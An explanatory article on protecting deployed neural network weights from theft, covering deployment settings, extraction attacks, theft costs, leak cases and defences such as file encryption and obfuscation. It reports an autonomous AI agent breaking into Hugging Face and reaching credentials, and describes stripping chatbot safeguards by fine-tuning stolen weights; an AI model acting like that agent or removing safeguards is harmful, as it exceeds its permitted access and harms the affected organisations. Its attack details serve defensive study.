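# Protecting deployed neural network models from theft

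## What a deployed model is and how it can be taken

Model theft is the unauthorised copying or imitation of a trained neural network, the type of program that recognises faces in photographs, transcribes speech and runs chatbots. It mainly concerns deployed models, which are in use outside the developer's laboratory. Many of them run on machines that the model's owner does not control, such as a customer's phone, a company's server or a computer in somebody else's data centre. Such a machine is an untrusted environment because its owner or administrator may try to take the model. To protect their models, engineers encrypt the model files, design models that give poor answers without a key, use protected areas inside processors, and add hidden marks that identify a copy.

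### Weights and inference

A neural network turns an input into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes on the result. During training, a computer runs the network on many examples and adjusts the weights a little each time, until the outputs are right often enough. The network's architecture is the number, kinds and order of its layers. The weights and architecture together make up the model.

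Inference means running the finished model on new inputs. It leaves the weights unchanged, but the processor has to read them for every answer, which causes most of the difficulty in protecting them. Encryption protects a stored file, but an encrypted network cannot do inference, according to *Model Copyright Protection in Buyer-seller Environment* (2023). The weights therefore have to be decrypted on the machine that runs the model. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026), in *CloakLM*, add that deployment exposes weights in a way that training does not. Weights in training change constantly and sit in a few tightly managed clusters, whereas a deployed model keeps the same weights through millions of requests, so an intruder can read them repeatedly and assemble a full copy from partial captures.

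The research organisation RAND (2024) defines weights as a model's learnable parameters and explains that a thief would want them more than anything else the developer has. Reproducing them requires the training data, the computing power and the developer's improvements to the training method, but using stolen weights requires only the architecture and enough computing power for inference. The architecture is a weak obstacle, since a thief may be able to infer it from the structure of the weights. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) states that the architecture of current language models is largely standard and often public. Weights are also easier to steal than design knowledge. According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), weights form a single digital artifact, while design knowledge is scattered over source code, documents and people's memories.

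Two sums show how small that artifact can be. BERT base, a language model that Google published in 2018, has about 110 million weights. Stored as ordinary 32-bit numbers, they take 4 bytes each:

110,000,000 × 4 bytes = 440,000,000 bytes, or 440 MB.

The weights file in Hugging Face's *bert-base-uncased*, the model's page on a site where developers share models, is 438 MB. Qualcomm's *Bert-Base-Uncased-Hf*, a version of the same model packaged for phones and similar devices, has a listed size of 418 MB, which agrees if a megabyte there means 1,048,576 bytes. The second sum is for a chatbot-sized model with 7 billion weights at 16 bits, or 2 bytes, each:

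7,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 14,000,000,000 bytes, or 14 GB.

Modular's *Calculating GPU memory for LLMs* gives the same figure and notes that such a model may load on a single graphics processor (GPU) with 16 GB of memory. Developers often store weights less precisely to save space. The cloud company CoreWeave's rule of thumb is that a billion weights need 2 GB at 16 bits, 1 GB at 8 bits and 0.5 GB at 4 bits, so the 7-billion-weight model needs about 3.5 GB at 4 bits. Even the 14 GB version fits on a cheap memory stick and takes under twenty minutes to transfer over a 100-megabit-per-second connection. The largest models are harder to steal than phone models because their weights reach terabytes, and RAND counts this size as an advantage to the defender because such a large transfer is easier to notice or block.

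### Fine-tuning from a public base model

Most developers start from a model that has already learned general patterns from a very large body of data, then train it further on a smaller set of examples for their own task. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology of the US standards institute NIST, calls the first stage pre-training and the second fine-tuning. A public base model is a pre-trained model that anyone can download. An insurer might take BERT base, fine-tune it on its own claims letters and ship the result in an app. The practice is very common. In July 2026, Hugging Face held 6,797 fine-tuned versions of BERT base, according to the site's page for one small model, *fine-tuned-bert*. Qualcomm's packaging tool also accepts a developer's own fine-tuned weights in place of the public ones.

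Fine-tuning a public model saves the owner money, but it also leaves the owner with less to keep secret. A thief can download the same base model, so the owner can protect only the difference between its fine-tuned weights and the public ones. In *No Privacy Left Outside*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023) assume an attacker who starts with the public model and looks for what the owner added. They found that earlier work on protecting models had not systematically tested its defences against such an attacker. A defence that hides some of the weights may therefore hide less than it appears to, because the thief already has similar ones.

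### Where models run and what the machine's controller can read

Four settings cover nearly all deployments.

| Where the model runs | Who controls the machine | What that party can read |
|---|---|---|
| Phone or appliance | The user | The stored model file, and the weights in memory during inference |
| Customer's own server | The customer's administrators | The same, on hardware suited to copying and testing large models |
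| Rented cloud machine | The model's owner runs the software; the cloud operator holds the hardware | Memory and data links underneath the owner's software |
| Owner's service behind an interface | The owner | Everything, but customers see only the answers |

Owners put models on devices so that the user's data stays on the phone, answers come faster, and the app works without a connection. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) points to health care and finance, where rules often limit the transfer of data to outside servers. But anyone with physical access to the device, or with privileged software on it, can copy the complete model from storage.

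*SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences for AI on phones, describes how attackers copy a model. The model is usually stored in the app as a file with a recognisable extension, such as .tflite or .mlmodel, so an attacker can unpack the app and search for it. If the developer has encrypted the file, the app must still decrypt it before inference, and the attacker can monitor the running app and save the decrypted weights from memory. Other attacks infer the model's architecture from the phone's power consumption or the timing of its memory cache. Home-made encryption and unusual software can make a model hard to find and rebuild. Huang and colleagues still consider an attacker who targets the stored model more realistic than one who must tamper with another user's inputs, because the first can install the app on their own phone and work undisturbed.

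Running a model on a customer's server raises the same problem on a larger scale. A software company may license a model to a bank that refuses to send its records outside, and the bank's administrators then control the disk, the memory and the operating system. The servers can be large, because language models need gigabytes or even hundreds of gigabytes of memory for their weights and intermediate results, according to *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026). The vendor often worries less about outright theft than about a paying customer running the licensed weights on more machines than the licence covers. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026), a proposal for distributing models to customers' devices, treats preventing such copying as a basic requirement.

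When a model runs on a rented cloud machine, its owner installs and runs the software, while the cloud operator owns the servers, the cables between them and the GPUs. In the arrangement that Jain and colleagues describe, the weights move into GPU memory when the service starts and stay there, unencrypted, for as long as it runs. An intruder might reach them from another customer's machine on the same network, from a neighbouring GPU on the same high-speed links, or by fitting a listening device to the connection between a server's main processor and its GPU. None of these intruders has the software's record of which bytes belong to which layer, but they don't need it, because standard software stores weights in large unbroken blocks and reads them in a predictable order. An earlier attack, Hermes, rebuilt whole networks without loss using only the traffic between the processor and the GPU.

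How far to trust the operator is a matter of judgement. Jain and colleagues assume that the rented virtual machine is sound and design their defence against intruders outside it. They state that the defence fails against someone who has taken over the software layer beneath the virtual machine. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) lists such an attacker among the threats, an administrator with full privileges who inspects raw memory and extracts the weights. An owner who reads that a protection "works in the cloud" needs to know which of these intruders its designers meant to stop.

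In the last setting, the owner keeps the weights, and customers send inputs and receive answers over a network through a programming interface (API). If the owner hosts the service on rented machines, the cloud operator may be able to see the weights, while customers see only the answers. The same deployment can therefore face theft by customers and by the cloud operator, who have very different access to the model.

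### Copying the weights and imitating the answers

An attacker with white-box access can read a model's weights and the intermediate values it computes, while one with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs. Vassilev and colleagues also include knowledge of the training data in white-box access, and would call a thief who has the weights but not the data a "gray-box" attacker. The narrower definition is more useful for discussing theft, because a copied model runs without its training data.

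A thief with white-box access can copy the protected model (research papers often call it the "victim model"), and the copy has the same weights and accuracy. A thief with black-box access has to imitate the model, usually by collecting suitable inputs, sending them to it, recording its answers and training a new network on the pairs. The thief's model, whether copied or trained this way, is called a surrogate model.

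Vassilev and colleagues report a proof that exact extraction through queries is impossible. One reason is that renumbering the units inside a layer, together with their weights, leaves every answer unchanged, so an attacker cannot tell from the answers which arrangement the owner has. Even building a different network that is functionally equivalent is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method is known for the general case. These results offer owners limited reassurance, because a thief rarely needs a perfect match, only a model that does the job about as well, and researchers have also computed the weights of some networks algebraically from their answers.

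Copying a model works much better than imitating it, at least when the attacker can make few queries. Zhang and colleagues limited their attacker to fewer queries than 1% of the training set's size, and the model returned only a label, such as "cat", without a confidence score. An attacker who could also read all the weights reached 4.24 times the accuracy of one who could not. The label-only condition is realistic for phones, since all 24 popular Android apps the researchers checked returned only the label to the user. Outside this experiment, imitation through labels usually takes tens of thousands of queries, whereas white-box theft takes hardly any. Most protections for devices therefore try to restrict a white-box attacker to black-box access.

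The main hardware for hiding a model's weights from the person holding the device is the trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor designed to stop the machine's owner and operating system from reading or changing the memory and code inside it. Examples are Intel's SGX, AMD's SEV and Arm's TrustZone. If the weights stay inside the TEE and only answers come out, the person holding the device has only black-box access. Before sending any weights, the model's owner can also request attestation from the hardware, which is a signed statement of which code is running in the TEE. Zhang and colleagues assume the TEE is secure and leave aside attacks that infer its contents from timing and similar traces, but Tsiatsikas and colleagues note that numerous studies have found ways around hardware and software isolation.

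### Three yardsticks

Protections differ too much for a single score, but three measurements apply to all of them. One is how accurate the protected model remains for legitimate users, compared with the original. Critics of older methods objected that some changes to the weights reduced accuracy, and the problem persists. Huang and colleagues report an accuracy loss of up to 12.76% for THEMIS, a tool that marks models on phones by rewriting selected weights, when it has no labelled data.

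Speed needs to be measured alongside memory use and app size, because a method may improve one at the expense of another. One tool for disguising phone models adds only about 1% to the time per answer, but it adds about 20% to memory use and makes the app up to 59.8 MB larger. Encrypted computation, in which a machine works on numbers it cannot read, is usually criticised as slow, and Zhang and colleagues ruled it out for phones for this reason. They also report that running a whole model in a TEE can take up to 50 times as long as normal, although Jain and colleagues give an added delay of roughly 10 to 20% for protected hardware in data centres.

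When a protection acts also matters. Proactive protection prevents the theft or makes the stolen copy useless. A watermark is a signal the owner puts into a model to recognise a copy later. Critics object that it acts only after the theft, when the thief may already be using the model. A proactive method is judged by the accuracy of the surrogate model that a determined thief can still build. As long as the model answers queries, no protection on the device can push that accuracy below the black-box baseline, which is the accuracy the thief reaches without seeing any of the protected weights. A method that holds the surrogate to this baseline has therefore done as well as a device-side defence can.

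## Working out what a theft would cost and who could commit it

Trained models attract theft because building one takes money, data and skilled staff, while copying one takes a network connection and, for all but the largest, a few hours at most. The difference in cost runs to billions of dollars for a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) and is closer to tens of thousands for a small fine-tuned model like the insurer's.

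### What a model costs to build and to copy

Epoch AI, a research institute, has compiled what three developers spent in 2025. Two of them, the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, published detailed accounts when they went public in January 2026. The computing column covers research and development (R&D) and excludes the cost of answering customers' requests.

| Developer and period | Computing for R&D | Staff |
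|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, all of 2025 | $4,100 million | $2,900 million |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $48 million |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183 million | $72 million |

Spending has risen steeply since then. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, though that total does not separate training from serving customers.

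Only a small part of an R&D budget pays for the training run that produces the released model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI data up to July 2026 to show that the most expensive single run to date cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023. Training costs are growing 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026).

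Data is the hardest item to price, because developers seldom publish what they pay for it. One large cost became public in September 2025, when Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over pirated books. A 2024 study by Epoch AI left out data and divided the development cost of frontier models into hardware (47 to 67%), R&D staff (29 to 49%) and energy (2 to 6%).

For a small fine-tuned model the proportions are reversed, and computing costs almost nothing. Denain and Wu convert a quantity of computation into dollars like this:

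cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of the chip's peak speed that training achieves in practice. Suppose the insurer fine-tunes a 7-billion-weight public model on 20,000 claims letters of 500 tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one), and goes through them five times. That makes 50 million tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so the run needs

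6 × 7,000,000,000 × 50,000,000 = 2.1 × 10¹⁸ operations.

Denain and Wu assume a chip with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a utilisation of 15 to 35% and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. The run then takes between 1.7 and 3.9 GPU-hours and costs between $2.50 and $12. Real runs don't match such estimates exactly, but the order of magnitude is about right. In 2023 Stanford researchers fine-tuned Alpaca, a model of the same size, for less than $100 of computing. Most of the insurer's expense is people. If experts label the letters at $2 each and an engineer costing $15,000 a month works for three months, the labelling costs $40,000 and the engineer $45,000, a total of $85,000. A hundred failed runs would add at most $1,200.

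Copying the result costs very little. Moving data out of a cloud commonly has a list price of 9 cents a gigabyte, so transferring the insurer's 14 GB file would cost $1.26. Frontier developers do not publish the size of their models, but *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain*, an outsider's estimate on LessWrong, links Anthropic's Mythos 5 to a model of about 10 trillion weights. At 8 bits each, those weights would take up 10 terabytes and cost about $900 to move at the same price. The transfer would take about nine days at 100 megabits per second, or a little over two hours at 10 gigabits per second.

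Running the stolen copy is a bigger obstacle at that scale. Ten terabytes of weights would fill 125 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each, which would cost between $1.6 million and $3.3 million a year at Denain and Wu's hourly prices. A thief would therefore need an organisation to use a frontier model, unlike the insurer's model, which runs on one good graphics card.

### What a thief gains

The most obvious use of a stolen model is to launch a competing product without the labelling, experiments and training. Huang and colleagues warn that a thief can also reuse a model taken from one phone app across other systems. But the rival saves less than the owner spent. Denain and Wu point out that a company behind the frontier can learn which ideas work from publications, rumours and other firms' models, and so legally skip much of the experimentation. The stolen weights also don't include the know-how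 for building the next version.

Some thieves only want to use the model without paying, such as a customer who runs licensed weights on extra machines. In a related practice called LLMjacking, criminals hijack a company's account with an AI provider and sell access to it. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) quotes Google investigators who saw fraudulent charges above $100,000 in a day and totals of $1 million at some organisations. The victim can end LLMjacking by cancelling the stolen credentials, but this would not stop a thief who had already copied the weights.

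An attacker can also use a stolen copy to develop attacks on the original. With the weights, they can calculate how a small change to each pixel of an image would shift the model's output, change the pixels accordingly, and repeat until the copy gives a wrong answer. The original has the same weights, so it will make the same mistake, and its owner never sees the failed attempts. Huang and colleagues describe a further attack, in which someone takes a traffic-sign recogniser out of an app, implants a hidden reaction to a chosen pattern, puts the model back and places the pattern on real signs.

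The weights can also reveal information about the training data. A model usually makes smaller errors on examples it was trained on than on similar examples outside the training set, so a thief who already has someone's medical record can run it through the stolen copy to estimate whether it was used in training. Language models sometimes reproduce whole passages from their training data. These leaks would concern a hospital that trained a model on patient records, though they may not concern the owner of a model trained on published text.

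Finally, a thief can remove a chatbot's safeguards. The provider's filters run outside the model, so a stolen copy lacks them, and more fine-tuning can undo the model's training to refuse dangerous requests. In 2023, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish undid this training in the Llama 2-Chat models, the largest of which has 70 billion weights, for less than $200 each. This matters most for models more capable than any public one, because anyone can already strip the safeguards from a public model.

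### Who the thieves are

The people who might want these things start from very different positions.

| Thief | Access at the start | Budget and effort | Usual aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| User of the device | The file and memory of their own machine | Days or weeks of spare time, up to $10,000 | Unpaid use, fooling the original |
| Competitor | The product as sold | An engineering team, with lawsuits to fear | A rival product |
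| Insider | Valid credentials | Little money | Resale, a new job, publication |
| Criminal group | Bought or stolen passwords | About ten people for months, up to $1 million | Resale, extortion |
| State | None, but it can recruit insiders and tamper with hardware | From 100 people and $10 million to 1,000 people and $1 billion | Military or economic advantage |

The budgets for users, criminal groups and states are adapted from RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights, which gave developers their first widely used scale for rating attackers and the security needed to stop them. RAND sorted attackers into five classes, from an amateur with a few days and $1,000 to a state's top-priority operation lasting years, and matched each class with a level of security meant to stop it. It identified 38 distinct ways to reach the weights and concluded that resisting the most capable states would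 take much more investment over the following years.

RAND wrote its scale for frontier developers, who keep their weights in their own data centres, so most of the attackers it describes have to break in first. The scale understates the danger to a model on a phone, because the phone's user already has access to the device. Surveys keep finding apps that ship their models unprotected, so even attackers with the smallest budgets can often steal them. A competitor can get the same access by buying the product, or can train its own model on the original's answers without access to the file.

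Developers and regulators took up RAND's approach in 2025. Google DeepMind now uses RAND's levels in its security recommendations for weights. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced measures against theft by non-state attackers, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, calls for developers of the riskiest models to state which attackers their security should stop. RAND turned to the theft of design knowledge in its 2026 report.

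The budgets in the table may already be too high, because attackers can now hand some of the work to AI agents. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a July break-in by an autonomous AI agent, which reached internal datasets and credentials at the site where thousands of developers keep their models.

### Documented losses of weights

The most recent known case is the breach of Fireworks AI, a Californian company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. On October 6, 2026, it discovered that an intruder was using its internal credentials. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), which draws on the company's two bulletins, reports that the intruder had reached passwords and access keys that customers stored for their evaluation jobs. Fireworks said in the first bulletin that it had no evidence of access to customers' models or datasets.

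A second break-in followed on October 24, through an outside cloud provider that hosted the company's development machines. Fireworks published its second bulletin on November 9, after investigating the first breach further. The company now said that the intruder in that breach had reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, as quoted in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). David's summary describes the incomplete models as "incomplete model weights".

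"Incomplete" could mean parts of finished models or whole models whose training had not ended. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese news site DoNews, translates it as "unfinished". The difference matters to the affected customers because a half-trained model may already work quite well, whereas a fragment is of little use unless the thief can fill the gaps, for instance from the public base model. Fireworks specialises in serving open models, so many of its customers' own models are probably fine-tuned versions of public ones.

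The intruders were probably not after the weights. Fireworks linked the attack to a financially motivated LLMjacking group that trades in access keys. The known damage to customers also came from data other than the weights. Uber lost drivers' licence details, and Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) reports that chat transcripts were exposed.

A model's owner may learn of a loss slowly, as Notion's timeline shows. Fireworks told Notion on November 2 that intruders had accessed a small set of data, which turned out to be artificial test data. Four days later it warned that customer data might be involved, and it confirmed the final list only on November 8, a month after the first discovery. If such a provider holds an owner's weights, its first bulletin may report "no evidence of access" and later be revised.

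Fireworks has since revoked credentials, tightened its network and moved some training jobs into an isolated environment, according to 杨. It has not said how the intruders got its internal credentials.

Earlier leaks were more complete. In October 2022 intruders broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, a subscription service for stories and pictures, and its image model appeared online. In February 2023 Meta offered approved researchers the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights. About a week later somebody posted them for public download. Meta asked websites to take the copies down, but five months later it released the successor, Llama 2, openly for commercial use.

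In the third leak, in January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a 70-billion-weight language model called Miqu to Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that it was an old Mistral model and that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. Mistral had built the model by retraining Meta's Llama 2 and had watermarked the leaked copy.

In all four cases, the weights got out through people who had permission to hold them or through a breach of ordinary account and server security. No thief had to defeat a protected processor or work out the weights from a model's answers. Four cases are far too few to estimate how often models are stolen, particularly because a company that ships an unprotected model in an app would rarely notice if someone copied it.

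### How much protection is worth buying

An owner can still make a rough estimate. After a theft the owner still has the model, so the loss is the advantage of being the only one to have it. That advantage cannot be worth much more than a rival would have to pay for the cheapest legal substitute, which means either building an equivalent model or adapting a public one. It also shrinks as the model ages. If it falls steadily to zero over the model's useful life, and a theft is equally likely at any time, then on average half of it is left when the theft happens:

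expected loss = q × T × ½ × (the smaller of R and A)

Here q is the probability of theft per year, T the useful life in years, R the cost of rebuilding the model, and A the price of a near-equal open-weight alternative, including the work of adapting it. The formula works for small probabilities. It should include lost sales only if a rival using the cheapest legal substitute would not have taken them anyway. It excludes harm to the public from a powerful model without safeguards, which is one reason regulators don't leave this calculation to frontier developers alone.

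Take a company that sells a model for spotting faults in machine parts and installs it on its customers' servers. Rebuilding the model would cost $2 million, mostly for labelled photographs. A rival could adapt a public image model to nearly the same standard for $1.2 million. The company expects the model to last three years and guesses that the risk of theft is 10% a year:

0.10 × 3 × ½ × $1,200,000 = $180,000.

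The expected loss depends most on the guess about the yearly chance of theft. Over the three years, it is $36,000 if that chance is 2% and $360,000 if it is 20%. At 10%, a protection that would stop two thirds of thefts is worth up to $120,000 over the same period.

The protection budget has to cover slower inference as well as engineering. Jain and colleagues estimate that protected data-centre hardware adds a delay of roughly 10 to 20%. If the servers cost $200,000 a year and the company has to add servers in proportion to the delay, the extra servers cost $60,000 to $120,000 over three years. That leaves some of the budget for engineering at the lower figure but none at the higher.

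The answer can also change after the purchase. Suppose a year later somebody releases a public model that a rival can adapt for $100,000. The expected loss over the remaining two years drops to 0.10 × 2 × ½ × $100,000 = $10,000, which is less than the extra servers cost in a single year, so the company should switch the protection off. Such a release is quite likely. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the gap between the top models is shrinking and that competition is moving towards cost and reliability. Rebuilding a model also gets cheaper. According to Epoch AI, the performance a dollar buys in AI chips grows by 49% a year, so computing that costs $100 today would cost about $67 next year.

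For the insurer, protection is a waste of money from the beginning. Its model sorts incoming letters by department. It cost $85,000 to make, but a rival could get nearly the same result from a newer public model and a few hundred labelled letters for about $10,000, and the insurer plans to replace it within a year. At a 10% risk the expected loss is

0.10 × 1 × ½ × $10,000 = $500.

Protecting the model would take two weeks of an engineer's time, which would cost about $7,500. Even if theft were certain, the loss would be only $5,000, so the insurer should ship the model as it is, provided that a copy could not reveal confidential information from the letters used to train it.

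The result would be different if the same model approved small claims for payment. A fraudster with a copy could privately test wordings until one was approved. The price of a public alternative doesn't limit that loss, because only the insurer's own model decides which claims the insurer pays. If a theft would lead to $200,000 in false claims, the expected loss at the same 10% risk is $20,000. A protection that stopped two thirds of thefts would then be worth about $13,300, well above the cost of the engineer's two weeks.

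## Encrypting the model file and disguising the code around it

Developers usually start protecting a model by encrypting its file. Some also disguise the model's structure, or the program that runs it, so that a thief who opens the app cannot easily tell what is inside. Both measures require few resources and barely change the model's answers. But the device still needs usable weights whenever the model runs, and anyone who controls the device can observe the calculation.

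### How an encrypted model reaches the processor

Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with a secret number, the key, can restore it. Some developers encrypt the model before putting it in the app package, the archive that users download from an app store. Anyone who unpacks the app then finds only meaningless bytes where the model should be. Other developers leave the model out of the package and have the app download it after installation. This hides the model from anyone who inspects only the package, but the file still ends up on the phone.

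The app needs the key before it can run the model. The simplest place for the key is the app's own code, but then every copy of the app contains it. An app can also fetch the key from a server. With Apple's development tools, for example, an iPhone app with an encrypted model gets the key from Apple the first time it loads the model. Companies that sell ready-made models to app developers often add a licence check. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) describes how the seller's software looks for a valid licence in the app before it releases the key.

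The app then decrypts the file into working memory and passes the weights to an inference library, such as Google's TensorFlow Lite, which carries out each layer's calculations. The weights must be decrypted first because multiplying inputs by weights encrypted this way would give meaningless results. A developer can decrypt one layer at a time and erase it straight afterwards, so that the whole model is never in memory at once, but each layer's weights still appear there every time the model runs. Moving the key into the phone's protected key store doesn't prevent this, because the store protects only the key. Keeping the weights out of ordinary memory requires protected hardware or a way of calculating on encrypted numbers.

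File encryption costs very little. Decryption restores the weights exactly, so accuracy stays the same. At 1 gigabyte per second, a modest speed for a recent phone, decrypting BERT base takes

440 MB ÷ 1,000 MB per second = 0.44 seconds.

The app decrypts the model once, when it loads it, so later answers come as fast as before. Memory use can rise, because an app can read parts of an unencrypted file from storage as it needs them but has to hold decrypted weights in working memory. Encryption stops a rival who downloads the app and searches the package, as well as anyone who automatically scans thousands of apps for models.

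A developer can also tie the key to one app. Huang and colleagues describe MMGuard, a tool that derives the key from the digital signatures of the app and its owner, so the model gives useless answers if someone moves it to another app. MMGuard also checks at startup whether anyone has changed the model. It lengthened startup by 50 to 69%, or 449 milliseconds on average, and worked on 37 of the 43 apps tested. However, the user can tamper with both the key derivation and the check, because they run on the user's phone.

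### What surveys of real apps found

The standard measurement of how developers protect their models is a study that Sun and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2021. They collected 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese stores, Tencent My App and 360 Mobile Assistant. Their software unpacked each app, searched for the names of known machine-learning libraries, and identified likely model files by name, folder and size. It found 1,468 apps with models on the device. The true number was probably higher, because the software missed 30 of 219 apps that the researchers already knew used machine learning.

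To tell whether a file was encrypted, Sun and colleagues measured its entropy, which depends on how evenly the 256 possible byte values occur in it:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the file's bytes that have the value i. If all 256 values are equally common, H is 8, and a well-encrypted file comes very close to that. Unencrypted models usually scored between 3.5 and 7.5. The researchers set the threshold at 7.99 and excluded compressed files, which also look random. They counted only encryption as protection, so an app that merely disguised its model counted as unprotected.

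By this test, 602 of the 1,468 apps (41%) had no protection, so anyone who unpacked them could take their models. In the 360 store, 66% of apps encrypted their models, compared with 59% in Tencent's store and only 26% on Google Play. Much of the difference probably comes from the software that developers used. More than 79% of apps built on the framework of SenseTime, a Chinese seller of face-recognition models, had encrypted models, compared with around 20% of those built on Google's TensorFlow. Sun and colleagues note that some frameworks include encryption, so developers don't have to add it. Of the 6,522 models, 4,254 (65%) were unprotected, although the paper prints 77%.

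The researchers then tested whether they could recover the encrypted models from running apps. They chose 82 apps but could trigger the machine-learning feature in only 29, partly because many Chinese finance apps required a local bank account. They recovered decrypted models from 18 of the 29, which is 62% (the paper says 66%). The sample is too small and selective to give a reliable rate for all apps. But the researchers deliberately used simple methods, and a more skilled attacker would probably have recovered more.

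For most of the recovered models, the app kept the decrypted weights in memory longer than necessary and didn't erase them before freeing the memory. Additional encryption made no difference. One loan app encrypted its model for reading identity cards, packed it into an archive with other files and encrypted the archive too, but the plain weights still ended up in memory. A malware detector encrypted the list of features its model expected as input instead of the model itself, and the researchers recovered that list as well.

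Sharing models between apps makes each failure worse. Only 22% of the encrypted models were unique to one app, and one model, which checks that a live person is in front of the camera, appeared in 81 apps. Identical encrypted files open with the same key, so a thief who gets the model from the weakest app also has the model used in the others. The 18 successful recoveries therefore affected 347 apps, about 40% of those with encrypted models. Developers also left licence files unprotected in their apps, and in 60 cases different companies' apps contained the same licence. An offline licence from Face++, another seller of face-recognition models, cost $50,000 to $200,000 a year at the time, so a thief could save a lot of money by copying only the licence.

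Sun and colleagues reported their findings to 12 companies, and five replied. Two of the five said they had no practical way to protect their models, and one of these was waiting for better hardware.

Later surveys suggest little has improved. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *A First Look at On-device Models in iOS Apps*, collected 2,907 iPhone apps up to September 2022 and found 1,883 models in 334 of them. They found obfuscation (deliberate disguise) in only 10.63% of the models. Apple's model format, Core ML, doesn't give other developers access to the weights, but the researchers still fooled all ten Core ML models they attacked by making small changes to the inputs, with an average success rate of 75%. According to Huang and colleagues, the attack used the Android versions of the same apps as a guide, so a developer who protects only the iPhone version may gain little.

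The tool DeMistify (2024) made large-scale theft easier by reusing the part of an app that already runs the model, so a thief may not have to understand the file format or prepare the inputs. Tsiatsikas and colleagues report that it reused models from 1,250 of 1,511 apps (82.7%). In another test, the watermarking tool THEMIS could read and rewrite the models in 327 of 403 Google Play apps.

The newest survey, *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, 2026), covers Apple's own models rather than those in other developers' apps. It examined 1,137 model files from Apple's operating systems, including iOS 26, and found readable weights in 368 (32%). The other 769 were not necessarily encrypted, because the test recognised weights in compiled models only if they were stored as ordinary 32-bit numbers. The researchers also converted 155 compiled models that standard tools couldn't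 open into a format those tools could read. An unusual file format is therefore weak protection, even if it is undocumented.

### Disguising the model's structure

Once an app has decrypted its model, the model is usually in a standard format that a thief can run with ordinary software. Disguise is meant to make this harder. A TensorFlow Lite file lists the model's layers with their types, settings and weights. *ModelObfuscator* (Zhou, Grundy and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that scrambles this list and produces a modified inference library that can still run the model.

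The tool first gives every layer a random name, so that "Conv2D", a common type of layer in image recognition, might become "Tozwyu". In the ten test models, 510 layers with 50 type names turned into 510 layers with a different name each. Next, the tool moves the weights out of the model file and into the library's code. An ordinary layer computes

Y = σ(WᵀX + b),

where X is the input, W and b are the layer's weights, and σ is a simple fixed function. The disguised file shows only Y = g(X), and the code for g contains W and b. The tool also falsifies the layout by listing wrong output sizes and adding connections and layers that have no effect on the answer.

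In a test with 1,000 random inputs, the disguised models gave exactly the same outputs as the originals. Standard conversion tools opened at least nine of the ten originals but none of the disguised versions. The main overhead is a larger app, because each renamed layer needs its own copy of the library code. For the largest model, which estimates distances in a photograph, the model file shrank by 66.3 MB while the library grew by 126.1 MB.

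A year later, several of the same researchers defeated this disguise. In *DynaMO*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024) recovered an average of 98.76% of the weights from ten disguised models, in 5 to 20 minutes per model. The attack worked because the library has to assemble each layer's true weights before it can compute that layer's output, however the file is disguised.

Their replacement, also called DynaMO, rescales the weights of some layers and reverses the effect in later layers, which reduced the share of weights recovered to 52.52%. This figure probably overstates the protection, because it counts only weights that match the originals. The changes cancel out, so a full copy of the rescaled layers gives the same answers as the original model. A thief would still have to work out what each layer does, and the attack identified only 57.6% of the layer types correctly.

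### Replacing the model file with program code

Another approach removes the model file altogether. *Model-less Is the Best Model* (Zhou, Grundy and colleagues, 2024) presents CustomDLCoder, which turns a model into an ordinary C++ program. It finds the pieces of the TensorFlow Lite library that the model uses, fills in the settings and weights, and joins the pieces in the right order. It then compares the program's outputs with the original model's on 100 random inputs. The developer can scramble the program further with the tools that software companies already use to protect their code.

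The generated programs were faster and smaller than the originals because they contained only the code they needed and didn't have to interpret a model file first. The gains varied, and one of the 11 test models ran slightly slower on the phone. The table gives averages for all three tools, each compared with the unprotected models in its own test.

| Tool | Change in outputs | Time per answer | Memory | App or program size | Weights recovered from the running model |
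|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelObfuscator | None | +1% | +20% | +3.2 to +59.8 MB | 98.76% |
| DynaMO | About 1 part in 7 million | +1% on a phone | +28% | Not reported | 52.52% |
| CustomDLCoder | None | −24% on a phone | −36% on a phone | −44% | Not tested |

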